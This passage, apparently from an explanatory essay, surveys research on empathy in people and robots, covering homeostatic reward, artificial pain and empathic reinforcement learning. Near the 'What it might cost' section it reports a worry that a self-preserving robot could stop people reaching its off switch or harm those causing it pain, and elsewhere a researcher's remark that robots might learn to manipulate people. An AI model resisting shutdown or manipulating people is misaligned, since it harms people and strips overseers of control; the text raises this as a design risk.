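Bird and colleagues tested this in 2010 with autistic and non-autistic participants. According to *The alexithymic brain*, participants in a scanner saw a coloured arrow signalling that their partner was about to feel pain. In both groups, participants with higher alexithymia scores had a weaker response in the anterior insula. Alexithymia therefore seemed to explain the weaker response better than autism did. *Alexithymia as a Transdiagnostic Precursor to Empathy Abnormalities* reports that alexithymia is more common among autistic people than in the general population, so a researcher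 who didn't measure it could easily mistake its effects for those of autism.

In 2014 Bird and Viding proposed a self-to-other model that would account for the result, in which people represent others' emotions with the same system that represents their own. Sam's crying would put Mia's system into a state of distress. By default she would treat the distress as hers, and a separate switch would let her treat it as his. On this model, someone who represents their own emotions poorly will also have trouble feeling what others feel.

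Later results only partly agree. *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* describes one study in which alexithymia helped explain differences in affective but not cognitive empathy, and another in which an autism diagnosis predicted both kinds better than alexithymia did. *No Words for Feelings?* found weaker emotional empathy in mentally healthy people with high alexithymia, but calls two decades of research on the alexithymic brain "frustratingly inconsistent".

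Even if Bird and Viding are right, people with alexithymia do have feelings. *The alexithymic brain* suggests that, at a basic level, they may feel their own pain more strongly than other people do. They have difficulty working out what they feel. So these studies are evidence that having had a feeling may not be enough to share it when someone else has it, but they don't address people who have never had the feeling.

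### Whether a shared past helps

Even if people can understand an experience they have not had, having had it might still help. Hodges and colleagues tested this in 2010 by showing sixty women videotapes of new mothers. Twenty had never been mothers, twenty were pregnant for the first time and twenty had just had their first baby. The closer a viewer's experience was to the mothers', the more concern she expressed. The mothers later saw the viewers' responses and found more empathy in those from women with closer experience.

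But the experienced viewers were no more accurate about the mothers' thoughts and feelings. Those who were new mothers tended to project their own experiences onto the women they watched. The study had only twenty viewers in each group, so it could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. Israelashvili and colleagues also criticise its small sample.

Their own four studies involved 803 people, and they initially expected experience to help. In the first study, 207 Americans watched young women describe upsetting events from their lives, such as a fight with a parent. The viewers rated how strongly each speaker felt ten emotions, and the researchers compared these ratings with the speaker's own. Among viewers told to imagine how the speaker felt, those with more experience of a similar event were less accurate. Each extra standard deviation of experience was associated with a drop of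 0.45 standard deviations in accuracy. Experience made no difference among viewers told to imagine themselves in the speaker's place.

The second study, with 201 people, also found that viewers who had been through something similar were less accurate about how the speaker felt. Viewers who first rated how they would feel in the situation were less accurate too. The last two studies used new videos, and viewers with similar experience were again less accurate. In the fourth, these viewers became more distressed, which partly explained their lower accuracy.

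These studies have a weakness in how they measured experience. Viewers rated how familiar the event was, and could count something that had happened to a person they knew. Viewers who tend to pick high numbers on any scale would both report more experience and overrate emotions the speaker had hardly felt, which might account for some of the effect. Still, Mindful reports a similar result from a study by Kang, in which people who said they had shared a speaker's experience were worse at understanding the speaker's emotions and remembered fewer details of the story.

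Distress might explain why experience can increase concern without improving understanding. Salles, Fadel and Mograbi (2024), in *Moderate similarity leads to empathic concern*, found that people felt more concern for someone in pain whom they saw as similar to themselves, but that high similarity could also cause personal distress. Currently having the same problem doesn't guarantee kindness either. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* reports that people with spinal injuries and chronic pain were less inclined to respond helpfully.

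### Judging someone who gives up

People who have endured a hardship can also be harsher towards others who fail to endure it. In the first study in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren, 2015), 54 people who had signed up to plunge into icy water in Chicago read about Pat, a man who lost his nerve and left without going in. Some read about him before their own plunge, and others up to a week afterwards. Those who had already plunged felt less compassion for Pat and more contempt.

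Ruttan and colleagues then asked 135 students to judge an employee who had given up on an exhausting memory test. Some students were in the middle of the test, some had taken it a week earlier and some had never taken it. Another 227 people read about an unemployed man who gave up looking for work and started selling drugs. Finally, 323 people read about a bullied teenager who either put up with the bullying or lashed out and injured other students.

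| Person judged | Rating | Judges who had never faced it | Judges facing it now | Judges who had come through it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pat, who avoided the icy water | compassion, 1 to 7 | 4.60 | not tested | 3.54 |
| employee who gave up on the test | competence, 0 to 100 | 47 | 54 | 42 |
| unemployed man who sold drugs | compassion, 1 to 7 | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.36 |
| bullied teenager who lashed out | compassion, 1 to 7 | 5.43 | not tested | 4.89 |
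| bullied teenager who endured it | compassion, 1 to 7 | 5.68 | not tested | 5.98 |

Ruttan and colleagues explain the harsher judgements by what people remember. Someone who once lost a job can recall that it was awful, but she can't bring back the feeling, and she knows she got through it. The problem therefore looks easier than it did at the time. In the unemployment study, people who had since found work rated unemployment as easier to overcome, and this partly accounted for their lower compassion.

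Perhaps the people who had taken the plunge had discovered that icy water is not so bad. The memory test makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, since students in the middle of it also knew what it was like and were the most generous judges. But their generosity makes another result look stronger than it is. For both the memory test and unemployment, Ruttan and colleagues compared people who had come through the hardship with a combined group of those still in it and those who had never faced it. The gap between people who had come through and those who had never faced it was smaller.

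The unemployed man and the violent teenager had also done something wrong, so people who had coped without breaking the law may have been judging their conduct as well as their weakness. But when the same violence came from grief over a dead sibling, people who had been bullied judged it no more harshly than anyone else did, so their harshness seems specific to the hardship they had been through. They felt somewhat more compassion than others for the teenager who endured the bullying, although this difference could be due to chance.

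Few people expect this. When Ruttan and colleagues asked 112 people which of two teachers would punish the violent teenager less, 99 chose the one who had overcome bullying himself.

### How much experience empathy requires

A person can understand another's feeling without having had the same experience. People who have never felt pain can recognise it in a face and say how much an injury would hurt. Shared experience can increase concern, but it can also lead people to mistake their own reaction for someone else's, or to forget how hard the experience was. The claim that one must have felt the same thing is more plausible for affective empathy, since pain-insensitive people were less upset by the silent clips. Even so, they were not indifferent, and some were very empathic.

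The evidence fits the idea that people need a comparable experience, but it doesn't establish it. Danziger suggests that pain-insensitive people draw on emotional pain, which would mean that grief or rejection can stand in for a broken finger. They could also have learned about pain by listening to and watching others, without drawing on their own feelings. Researchers could compare pain-insensitive people who have had a lot of emotional pain with others who have had little. If they do draw on emotional pain, those who have had more of it should give the silent clips higher ratings, even after the researchers control for general empathy.

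Whether empathy requires any feelings depends partly on how it is defined. Affective empathy does, because it is itself a feeling. Cognitive empathy is not a feeling, but it is unclear whether Mia could have learned to understand Sam's hurt and embarrassment, or could want him to be better off, if she had never felt anything.

Human cases can't answer these questions because everyone in these studies had feelings. The people who could not feel pain could still be sad or afraid, and the people with paralysed faces conveyed emotion in their voices. Even people with psychopathy, who can have intact cognitive empathy despite shallow emotions, have been angry, bored and pleased, and may have used those feelings to learn what other people's are like.

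Everyone who learns about feelings from other people also has feelings of their own, so researchers can't separate the two sources of knowledge by studying people. They could try with robots, by training two on the same examples and giving only one of them internal states that work somewhat like pain.

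## Giving a robot states of its own that can go well or badly

Suppose the robot at the playground has a good camera, a face that can look sad and software that labels Sam's crying "distress". It could look sad whenever he cried, but nothing would be going badly for the robot. If an engineer swapped the labels for distress and delight, it would smile at his crying, and nothing else about it would change. To share Sam's distress, the robot would need a state of its own that was bad for it.

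MEI's distress state was a step in this direction, because a low battery or a hot motor can stop a robot from working. Other researchers want robots to have much more at stake.

### Damasio's account of feeling

Many of their proposals start from Antonio Damasio's idea that feelings register how well the body is doing. A baby's body works only while its temperature, blood sugar and other internal quantities stay within certain limits. Biologists call keeping them there homeostasis. When she gets cold, nerves signal this to her brain, which registers the signals as unpleasant, and she cries until someone wraps her up. Damasio calls feelings like this homeostatic, to distinguish them from emotional feelings. According to Closer to Truth's *Damasio’s Homeostatic Feelings and Emergence of Consciousness*, he thinks they continuously represent how close the body is to its ideal state.

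Cold is bad for the baby whatever anyone calls it, because prolonged cold will kill her. A robot's "unpleasant" state has no such consequence unless it tracks something the robot depends on, and the robot with the sad face has no state that does. In the Science News interview *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, Damasio said that conscious robots would need "a bit of vulnerability" and some way to sense deviations in their own condition.

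### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) proposed a class of robots with that vulnerability. They start from the usual definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and ask whose goals those are. A chess program's goal belongs to the people who built it. Man and Damasio think an intelligent machine should have its own overarching goal, to preserve itself, and should evaluate everything else partly by how it affects that goal.

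Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes a proposal to give a robot a soft body with embedded sensors. The robot could detect a cut in its skin that threatened the parts underneath, then start repairing it. A neural network would learn which events outside the robot accompany which changes inside it, much as a network can learn which lip movements accompany which sounds. The robot might learn that rose bushes come before cuts without being programmed to avoid roses.

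A steel robot can also overheat or run out of power, so the argument doesn't depend on softness. A soft body probably helps because it can be slightly damaged in many ways and places, which gives the robot more to learn from than a body that works until it breaks.

Man and Damasio cite existing work on electronic skin that detects and locates damage, and on soft materials that repair themselves, but they proposed the whole machine without building it. The underlying idea is much older than soft robotics. *Homeostasis as a foundation for adaptive and emotional artificial intelligence* recounts that in 1952 the British cyberneticist William Ross Ashby described a "homeostat", a device that changed its own settings to regain stability when something disturbed it, though few people would say it felt anything.

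Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, argue in Science Robotics that vulnerability is a matter of safety. They write that existing work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise feelings and perform the right responses, but neglects affect. They compare the result to a sociopath, who can read people well without caring what happens to them, and conclude that preventing this outcome requires AI that is both vulnerable and fully empathic.

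Psychopathy is a problem for this argument. People with psychopathy have bodies as vulnerable as anyone else's, and they have some concern for their own welfare but little for other people's. So even if a robot needs vulnerability to have affective empathy, vulnerability alone would not make it care about anyone else. Christov-Moore and colleagues also call for empathy, but nobody knows how to guarantee it.

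It also matters who decides what counts as harm to the robot. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable describes a version of the proposal in which variables represent an AI's "integrity" or "health", and bad actions would upset their balance while good ones would stabilise it. Damasio has received a US patent for the idea, though Crable writes that such an AI may be some way off. If the designers decide which actions upset the balance, "health" is just their name for a score. A cut in a soft robot's skin is different because it makes the robot work less well whether or not anyone disapproves.

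### Reward as the reduction of a need

Sensing damage helps a robot only if it affects what the robot does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides what earns a reward. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) instead derives reward from the learner's internal condition. The work was meant to explain animal behavior, but its mathematics also applies to robots.

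Each internal quantity h has an ideal value h*, its set point. The learner's drive D measures how far it is from its set points:

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

H stands for all the internal quantities together, and the exponents n and m control how the drive grows as the deviations get larger. The reward from an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

For example, a robot might have one internal quantity, its battery charge, with a set point of 100. With n and m both equal to 1, the drive equals the missing charge. If the charge rises from 40 to 60, the drive falls from 60 to 40, so the reward is 20. If the robot then uses 15 units chasing a ball, its drive rises from 40 to 55, so the reward is −15.

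This simple version can't account for a hungry animal valuing food more than a full one does, so Keramati and Gutkin make n larger than m, and both larger than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single quantity is the square of the missing charge.

| Event | Charge | Reward, simple drive | Reward, squared drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| recharging when low | 40 to 60 | 20 | 2,000 |
| topping up | 80 to 100 | 20 | 400 |
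| chasing a ball | 60 to 45 | −15 | −1,425 |

The same 20 units now give the robot five times as much reward when its battery is low. An urgent need also makes it less rewarding to satisfy a different one. If the robot's motor is 50 units away from its ideal temperature, for example, recharging from 40 to 60 with the same exponents gives a reward of about 1,415 instead of 2,000.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses the same rule to model appetite for salt. In the model, an animal that already has enough salt gets a negative reward from more. A robot would likewise get a negative reward from more heat once its motor had reached the right temperature.

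Keramati and Gutkin proved that a learner seeking this kind of reward also keeps its body stable, provided that it discounts the future, meaning that it gives later rewards less weight. Their proof uses continuous time, but the idea is easier to see in steps. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight of a reward one step away, so that a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Each reward is Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁, and the total simplifies to

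Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The learner can't change its starting drive, D₀. It can increase the total only by making the later drives smaller, which means staying near its set points.

Without discounting, the learner earns no more by avoiding danger on the way. A robot that immediately charges from 40 to 100 earns 60. A second robot lets its battery run down to 5, losing 35, and then charges to 100, gaining 95. It also earns 60, although it nearly shut down. With γ = 0.9, the first robot still earns 60, but the second earns −35 + 0.9 × 95 = 50.5.

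A robot using the rule can also learn to act before anything has gone wrong. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which daily injections of alcohol lowered animals' body temperature. When a signal came before every injection, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Simulated learners that used the drive rule learned to do the same. A robot might similarly learn to charge before a long afternoon at the playground, instead of waiting until its battery was low.

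The robot might also learn to seek signs of charge instead of charge itself. Animals judge food partly by taste, before it affects the body, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why very tasty food can lead to overeating. Similarly, a robot that estimated its future charge from the click of the charger could learn to seek the click.

*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) notes that the theory has also been used to model risk aversion and cocaine addiction, and extends it to self-regulating agents. These models show how an internal need could shape everything a learner does. But a reward of 20 is a number, and the proof does not imply that receiving it feels like relief.

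### Artificial pain

A battery runs down slowly, but Sam's knee hit the ground in an instant. Minoru Asada thinks that sudden harm is the place to start. His hypothesis in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind* has five steps:

1. Engineers give a robot a nervous system for pain.
2. The robot develops a mirror neuron system, through which it may feel others' pain.
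3. Emotional contagion, affective empathy, cognitive empathy and sympathy follow.
4. A basic form of morality emerges.
5. The robot becomes able to act morally, and people may have moral duties towards it.

Work has begun on the first step. Asada's *Artificial Pain* describes a soft touch sensor made of a silicone rubber cylinder, with a disc containing iron particles inside it and four flat coils beneath the disc. Pressure on the rubber moves the disc, which changes the electrical properties of the coils, and the sensor uses these changes to estimate the force in three directions. Striking the sensor with a hammer produced a much sharper signal than rubbing it with a finger.

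Asada also cites a 2016 project by Kuehn and Haddadin on an artificial nervous system for robots, designed to produce reflexes to potentially damaging contact. Such reflexes could protect a robot's arm, but they don't require pain, because even people who touch a hot pan start to pull their hand away before they feel the burn.

Human pain carries two kinds of information through partly separate pathways. One kind covers where the injury is, how strong the pain is and whether it stings or aches. The other makes the pain unpleasant and gives the person a reason to stop it. Asada's sensor supplies some of the first kind. It can distinguish a hammer from a finger roughly as a microphone distinguishes a bang from a whisper, and neither device is worse off for what it detects.

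Asada lists connecting the two kinds of information as future work. An engineer could use the drive rule to do this by treating the condition of the robot's skin as another internal quantity with a set point. A blow that damaged the skin would then produce a negative reward, and the robot would learn to avoid hammers.

In the later steps of Asada's plan, the robot stores memories of its painful experiences. When it sees someone else in a similar situation, it shares their pain, recalls its own experience and uses it to decide how to help. A robot that had once trapped its finger in a gate might open the gate for a trapped child, but it might also share the child's pain and look away. Asada says that both the recall and the helpful behaviour still need to be developed, and he calls the generation of moral behaviour "the story of fantasy" for now.

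### Is a low battery a feeling?

A Roomba robot vacuum already returns to its charger when its battery runs low. This restores its homeostasis, but hardly anyone thinks the Roomba feels hungry. Lim and Yalçin ask what distinguishes a robot that has a low battery from one that feels bad about it.

Lim and Yalçin consider adding an artificial insula. The human insula is a brain region that monitors the condition of the body, and Damasio and others think it helps turn that condition into a feeling. In a robot, a low battery and a trapped wheel would both send signals to one central hub, which would classify them as bad. The hub could then turn on a red light and slow the robot down to save power, much as a tired dog lies down. They doubt that this is enough if the designers have only written a table of bad states and responses. The normal brain responses of people who cannot feel pain are another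 reason for doubt.

Functionalists are more optimistic, because they hold that a mental state depends on what it does and not on the material it occurs in. Pain, on this view, is the state that injury typically causes, that interrupts other activity and that teaches one to avoid the same injury. The Roomba's low battery does very little of this, since it only triggers a trip to the charger. A robot that learned by the drive rule would come closer, because its charge would affect the value of everything it might do, including things it was only planning. Functionalists could therefore agree that a Roomba doesn't feel hungry without ruling out feelings in a more complicated robot. But they still need to say how much of a feeling's role a robot's state must fill, since Ashby's homeostat shows how easily a machine can meet a weak standard.

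The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks the material probably does matter. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he defends the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He agrees with Damasio that emotions and moods are closely tied to regulating the body, which is why they feel good or bad. But he thinks this regulation goes much deeper than a few variables. Every cell in Mia's body constantly rebuilds the material it consists of, whereas a computer, like a car factory, doesn't produce itself.

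Someone could leave a robot with a flat battery in a cupboard for a month, recharge it and find it much as it was. But a living cell that goes without energy for long enough falls apart, and nobody can restart it.

Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, adds that what a brain does may be inseparable from what it is made of. Some neurons seem to fire to clear waste from their own metabolism. A silicon chip could copy their signals but would have no such waste to clear, so it would not be doing the same thing. He also argues that a simulation of a process usually isn't the process. A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, so a simulated body in distress may contain no distress. In April 2026, he argued again in Vancouver that conscious AI is very unlikely (Kossowska, 2026, *Prof. Anil Seth TED Talk*).

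One reply in the LessWrong discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* is that a simulated calculator really does add. Seth can accept this, since he says that simulating a process produces it when the process is itself a computation. This leaves open whether feeling is more like addition or more like rain, which a simulation does not produce.

Other critics question how Seth reaches his conclusion. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. If so, engineers might be able to build them into a machine. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes a biological view of consciousness but thinks Seth is probably wrong to base it on the theory that the brain works by predicting its inputs.

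Seth says he has no decisive argument and holds a minority view. He doesn't rule out artificial consciousness, and he considers it more plausible in machines that are more like living things. By that standard, Man and Damasio's self-repairing robot would be a better candidate for consciousness than a steel robot with the same software. It would still be much less like a living thing than a cell is if it patched its skin with factory-made material.

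No experiment can yet show whether a robot that avoids hammers and hurries to its charger feels anything, because it would behave the same way in either case. Seth's objection applies to the claim that the robot feels something. Even if he is right, a robot could have states that work like distress, which is what empathy requires in the weaker, functional sense.

### What it might cost to build them

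If such a robot felt distress, teaching it about pain could mean hurting it. Lim and Yalçin call this "morally fraught" and ask whether it is necessary and could be justified by the benefits. Asada expects that a robot able to treat others morally might deserve moral treatment in return, but under his plan the robot would have to experience pain before it reached that stage.

People who have never felt pain can still recognise it in others and care about it, which is some reason to think a robot wouldn't have to be injured to learn empathy. A designer might therefore start with milder states, such as a somewhat low battery. But the drive rule makes it impossible to avoid bad states altogether, because a robot at its set points has no drive to reduce and so can't earn a positive reward. If rewards were feelings, the robot could feel good only after something had gone at least slightly wrong.

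Copying could limit suffering, because one robot might go through the painful lessons and thousands of others could inherit what it learned. But if every copy also had working pain sensors, thousands of robots could suffer. Seth thinks creating conscious machines would be an "ethical disaster" partly because new suffering could spread so quickly.

Lim and Yalçin also worry that a robot driven to reduce its own pain would have something like a survival instinct and might try to remove the sources of its pain, including the people who wanted its empathy. This danger doesn't depend on whether the robot feels anything. If comforting Sam uses 15 units of charge and brings the robot no reward, it learns under the drive rule to leave him alone. It would also learn to stop people from reaching the switch if being switched off counted as a large deviation from its set points. The designer could make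 being switched off count as no deviation, but the robot would then have less at stake in staying on.

Man and Damasio expect a robot with feelings to be safe if it also has empathy. They propose two rules for it, "feel good" and "feel empathy", with an obligatory link between its own feelings and those of others. But in Asada's sequence, the robot's own pain comes first and its empathy develops later, so for a time it would have a reason to protect itself but not anyone else. It would be safer to take a robot through that period in simulation, or in a body too weak to hurt anyone.

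## How another's state could come to matter to a robot

A robot that avoids hammers and hurries to its charger has something at stake, but only for itself. Sam's pain could still be just another fact about the playground to it. Understanding Sam better wouldn't necessarily change this, because a machine can predict what someone will do without having a stake in what happens to them.

### Prediction without concern

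Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021), in *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, programmed a small robot at Columbia University to drive around a playpen towards green circles, which stood for food. The robot drove straight to the circle, took one bend or zigzagged. In a fourth pattern, it drove straight to the circle unless a red box hid the circle from it, in which case it stayed where it was. A neural network received images from an overhead camera, with no information about what the circles or boxes meant. Given only the start of a scene, it had to generate an image of the ending, with the robot's path shown as a dark smear. Burton reports in *Robot shows 'empathy' toward another robot in new study* that after two hours of camera footage, the network could predict the robot's path 98% of the time.

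In the trials with the box, the camera could see a circle behind the box but the robot could not, so the network had to base its prediction on the robot's view instead of its own. Chen called this ability "perhaps a primitive form of empathy", but it is at most a small part of cognitive empathy. Chen and colleagues deliberately did not ask whether the network had inferred the robot's goal, and the robot was only following a fixed program. Burton's article describes one robot watching another, but the observer was the network and its camera.

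The training scored the network on how closely its drawing matched what happened. If the robot sat behind the box and never reached the food, the best drawing showed it sitting there, and nothing in the training made this outcome worse than reaching the food. The same predictions could help a robot comfort Sam or cheat him, and Lipson told reporters that robots might come to anticipate how people think and learn to manipulate them.

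For the robot to care which outcome it gets, another's good or bad state has to count as good or bad for the robot too. This might happen as a side effect of the robot learning from its own rewards. Otherwise, an engineer could make the robot imagine itself in the other's place, tie its needs to the other's, or train it to represent itself and others more similarly.

### Does concern come free with learning?

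Mia can't experience every possible situation, so she has to estimate how good or bad new ones are from those she has experienced. A robot would have to do the same. Engineers call a learned function that makes such estimates a reward model.

Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that a learner of this kind will have some empathy by default. It needs a compact internal code to make sense of the world. An efficient code will use much of the same material for "someone is hugging me" and "someone is hugging Sam", because keeping separate versions of every concept for oneself and for others would take at least twice the memory and data. The reward model has learned that the learner's own hugs are good. Because Sam's hug is encoded similarly, the model gives it some value too, although the learner gets nothing from it. Millidge regards this as a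 generalisation error that happens to produce a basic form of empathy.

Millidge's theory predicts that people will empathise more with those who resemble them, and they do. They also empathise more with species more closely related to humans. But the perception-action model predicts much the same, so this isn't strong evidence for spillover. People with psychopathy often have blunted emotions and learn poorly from punishment, which suggests to Millidge that their reward models are faulty in general and that poor empathy is one result.

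The same reasoning is less encouraging for a robot, which may represent its own flat battery and a person's scraped knee so differently that little carries over from one to the other. Millidge hopes that learning from human text would bring an AI's representations of people closer to its representation of itself, but accepts that a very different body could keep them apart.

In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes (2024) replies that spillover happens but doesn't last. A child who loves tofu may expect to like feta the first time she sees it, because they look alike. Once she has tasted it, her opinion of feta no longer depends on her opinion of tofu. In the same way, a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy the sight of someone else's hug. But the sight doesn't bring the touch that made hugs good, so her reward model will learn not to expect reward from it.

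To see how the correction works, suppose that a robot's reward model has three features, "hug", "self" and "other", each with a weight that starts at 0. The model predicts a scene's value by adding the weights of the features present. After each experience, each of those weights changes by 0.2 × (reward − predicted value), which is the full version of the rule that described Mia's associations. The robot's own hugs bring a reward of 1, and other people's hugs bring a reward of 0.

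| Experience so far | "hug" | "self" | "other" | Value of own hug | Value of another's hug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| many hugs of its own | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| then one sight of another's hug | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| then four more | 0.27 | 0.50 | −0.23 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| then a long, even mixture of both | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 1 | 0 |

While the robot learns only from its own hugs, "hug" and "self" always occur together, so they share the credit for the reward equally. Someone else's hug contains "hug" but not "self", so the robot gives it a value of 0.5, which is the spillover Millidge describes. Almost all of this value disappears after the robot observes five hugs between other people without being rewarded. With more experience of both its own hugs and other people's, the robot values its own fully and other people's not at all.

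Millidge discussed this objection with commenters on his post, one of whom used the example of watching someone else eat chocolate. He answered that, as the theory predicts, people do lose some empathy with age and experience, and become desensitised to things they see often. The commenter suspected that people mostly learn to turn their attention away from upsetting sights.

Where empathy doesn't fade, Millidge thinks the brain uses the spillover. Another region might check whether the spillover came from a friend or an enemy, then supply a real reward or punishment. Pleasure at a friend's hug would then last, and so might pleasure at an enemy's fall. With this answer, Millidge gives up much of the original claim, because the lasting part of empathy now depends on an extra mechanism. Byrnes finds the answer too vague without an account of that mechanism.

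Byrnes also doubts that a passing error could explain how strongly people care. Some people submit to torture or completely change their lives out of empathy. Someone who felt no concern might be reminded of his own pain when he saw another man get punched, but he could tell himself that it wasn't his problem and carry on.

People may also come to care about others because others' happiness keeps bringing them benefits. A small child depends on her parents, so their good moods may predict good things for her. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that this could produce concern without any special mechanism. Byrnes replied that people readily drop childhood habits when their situation changes, and that adults no longer depend on their parents' moods. USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, reports some evidence against this reply from a psychological study. Participants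 came to care more about a person whose joy had been linked to rewards for themselves, and the effect lasted for at least a while after the rewards stopped. But because the rewards had come alongside the other person's joy, the study is closer to Heyes's paired experiences than to Millidge's spillover.

Byrnes thinks lasting concern needs a reward of its own. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into a part that learns during life and a "Steering Subsystem", which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Steering Subsystem contains genetically specified drives that make pain bad and food good when one is hungry, and he thinks other such drives underlie compassion, friendship and spite. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he calls one of these social drives "sympathy reward" and connects it with both compassion and dehumanisation.

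In the hug example, such a drive would give the robot an actual reward when it saw Sam's hug. If the reward were 0.3, the predicted value would settle at 0.3 instead of 0, and more experience would confirm it. Neither Millidge nor Byrnes has shown by experiment which account is true of people, but their dispute matters for design. Spillover would require only a general ability to learn, although the robot would probably lose it as it learned more. A social reward could last, but an engineer would have to build it in.

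### Imagining oneself in the other's place

The correction in the hug example happens because the robot compares its estimate of another's hug with its own reward. An engineer can prevent the correction by keeping the estimate and the reward separate. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) does this with a method loosely based on the golden rule, which says to treat others as you would want them to treat you.

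Their starting point was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward a learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s. Their version, Empathic DQN, has two such networks. One learns in the usual way from the robot's own rewards. The other chooses the robot's actions, and it learns from a mixture:

1. The robot acts, receives its reward r and sees the new situation s′.
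2. The program constructs an imaginary situation s″, in which the robot and the other individual have swapped places.
3. The robot's ordinary network estimates how good s″ would be for the robot.
4. The second network moves its estimate towards a weighted average of the robot's own prospects and its prospects in the other's place.

The average is

β[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)] + (1 − β)γ max Q(s″, a′)

where γ is the discount on later rewards and "max" means that the robot would take the best available action a′. Bussmann and colleagues call β selfishness. At β = 1 the robot considers only itself, and at β = 0 it considers only the other.

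For example, suppose a robot can either move next to a cat, where it could easily ram the animal, or stay back. Before weighting, the first part of the formula is 10 for moving in and 9 for staying back, and the second part is 2 for moving in and 8 for staying back. A selfish robot moves in. With β = 0.5, moving in scores 6 and staying back scores 8.5, so the robot stays back.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method in a simulated room containing a robot and a randomly wandering cat. The robot earned one point for each step it survived, up to 500. When the two collided, the one that had been above or to the right harmed the other, and a harmed cat left the room. The selfish robot did well by getting rid of the cat, the only danger. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They took longer to learn and survived less well at first, but eventually found ways to stay safe without harming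 it.

In another simulation, a robot shared nine batteries with a person who moved at random. For each of them, the first battery was worth 1 point and each additional one was worth 0.1 less than the one before. The researchers measured equality by doubling the smaller total and dividing it by the combined total, so an even split scored 1. If the robot took six batteries and the person took three, they would have 4.5 and 2.7 points, and the score would be 0.75. Equality was highest at β = 0.5. At 0.25, the robot left so many batteries that it ended up with fewer than the person.

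These results are averages of five runs in very simple worlds, and the program gave the robot a lot of help. It supplied the cat's location even when the robot couldn't see the cat, and it swapped their positions for the robot. The method also assumed that the cat liked whatever the robot liked. As Bussmann and colleagues point out, a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat would not. The toddler who fetches her own father for a crying friend makes a similar mistake, though she grows out of it.

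The formula includes no experience of the cat's actual welfare, so learning can neither remove the robot's consideration for the cat nor correct its idea of what the cat wants. The consideration would last as long as the designer kept β below 1, unless an engineer gave the robot armour. The robot would then learn that cats could no longer hurt it, and would imagine that being in the cat's place was safe too. Bussmann and colleagues suggest letting the other individual signal when something has hurt it.

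In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid assuming that everyone wants the same things. In their example, someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can understand a friend's delight in liquorice by imagining that the friend is eating chocolate. Their system watches another agent act, then uses an "Imagination Network" to alter that agent's situation as little as possible while making it one in which the learner would act the same way. The system then estimates the value of the altered situation with a copy of the learner's own Q-network.

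From these values, it works out the reward R that the other agent seems to get from each action:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)

The reward for a step is the value of taking it minus the discounted value of what comes next. In simulated games where agents collected coloured pellets, the network usually redrew the other agent's pellets in the learner's favourite colour. One game also had a button that determined which agent could harm the other. When the button's setting favoured the other agent, the network usually redrew the button in the setting that favoured the learner.

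Understanding what the other agent wanted didn't make the learner care about it. Senadeera and colleagues added concern separately, by including the other agents' estimated rewards in the learner's own. With two others, the learner's new reward was

R′ = λR + (1 − λ)(R₁ + R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the others' estimated rewards and the designers choose λ. In games with one other agent, they used an existing method for encouraging considerate behaviour. The table compares a learner that considered only itself with two versions of EMOTE, one of which redrew the scene piece by piece and the other as a whole.

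| Result | Selfish learner | EMOTE, piece by piece | EMOTE, whole scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| pellets taken from the two other agents | 2.38 and 1.66 | 1.88 and 1.25 | 1.75 and 1.08 |
| opened a door to free the other agent | 44% | 99% | 83% |
| opened a door to free the other's pellet | 9% | 40% | 38% |
| harmed an opponent, game 1 | 50% | 24% | 17% |
| won, game 1 | 46% | 40% | 41% |
| harmed an opponent, game 2 | 29% | 10% | 12% |
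| won, game 2 | 73% | 44% | 47% |

The considerate learners did less harm even though harming an opponent earned them points. In the second of these games, they gave up many wins by holding back. The kinder behaviour can't be attributed to EMOTE alone, because an earlier system that encouraged consideration in the same way, but estimated the other's rewards differently, also opened the door for the trapped agent 99% of the time. EMOTE did better than the earlier system when there was only a pellet behind the door, but it still left the door shut in most games.

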